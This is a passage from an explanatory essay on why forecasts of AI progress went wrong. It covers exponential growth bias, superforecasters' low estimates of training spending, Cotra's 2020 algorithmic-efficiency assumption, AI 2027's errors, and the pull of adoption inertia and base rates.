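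In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products. They expect the largest economic effects to take decades, because companies have to reorganize work, and regulators and customers have to trust the results. One precedent they cite is electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took about forty years.

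Some evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports them. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that AI web browsers struggled to attract users and that Walmart got disappointing results when it let customers buy through ChatGPT. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, said people were beginning to realize how much real-world inertia would delay social change, according to Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*. The AI Digest's respondents also overestimated public concern, but they greatly underestimated revenue, which depends on adoption. Customers can start paying for AI quickly without reorganizing their work, so revenue may rise long before productivity does.

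### What caused the errors

Several writers blame exponential growth bias for low forecasts of AI progress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) calls the repeated underestimates "exponential blindness". The blog post *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* agrees, and says that task lengths doubling twice a year would grow a millionfold in a decade. It also gives the doubling time as seven months, which would produce growth of about 145,000-fold, so rounding to six months makes the ten-year figure about seven times larger.

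The bias does not apply very well to benchmark scores. In the laboratory, people misjudged quantities that could grow without limit, whereas a score on MATH cannot exceed 100%. Scores often follow an S-curve, and someone can underestimate the steep part without misjudging compounding, because early scores may not show when the steep part will begin.

Spending on AI is a better test, since it can grow exponentially for years. Superforecasters' answers in the 2022 tournament implied that spending on the largest AI training runs would grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, according to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*. Epoch AI used 34% to 91%. At these rates, the superforecasters' starting figure of $35 million would grow to at most about $100 million in ten years, while Epoch's $60 million would grow to between $1.1 billion and $40 billion.

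The low growth rate alone doesn't show whether the superforecasters failed to compound growth or doubted that any company would keep raising its spending so fast. A researcher could find out by asking participants to state the growth rate they expect and then calculate the result.

Cotra's earlier forecast is a clearer case of poor data. In 2020 she built an elaborate model to estimate when AI companies could afford to train a human-level system, and its median was about 2050. Scott Alexander later compared its inputs with events, in a passage quoted under LessWrong's copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. He found that she had estimated spending and the price of computing well, but had assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at her rate and 243-fold at the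 actual rate.

Cotra had compounded correctly, but her 30% came mainly from one study of an image-recognition task that was already easy for AI. Algorithms turned out to improve much faster on difficult tasks. She had said that she was least certain about this input and had rounded it down. AI 2027 also suffered from poor data but erred in the opposite direction, overestimating how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. A reply on the AI Futures Project's blog explains that this was because METR had not yet published its experiment on the subject.

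The superforecasters may have given low probabilities because they often start from a base rate, meaning how frequently similar events have happened before, which is close to zero for an unprecedented achievement. Such caution usually works, and it helped on many of the tournament's questions because the dramatic event did not occur. On AI, however, it led them to underestimate progress. Neither base rates nor a general tendency to underestimate exponential growth can explain why the same superforecasters expected too much of hydrogen and carbon capture.

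The Olympiad question is further evidence against the bias as the main explanation. The Swiss students did far better with exponential growth when they had to name a date instead of a quantity. Tournament participants also forecast a date, the year in which AI would win gold, yet both groups gave this the lowest probability of the AI outcomes. They had no obvious quantity to extrapolate, so their mistake probably came more from misjudging the difficulty of the problems than from arithmetic.
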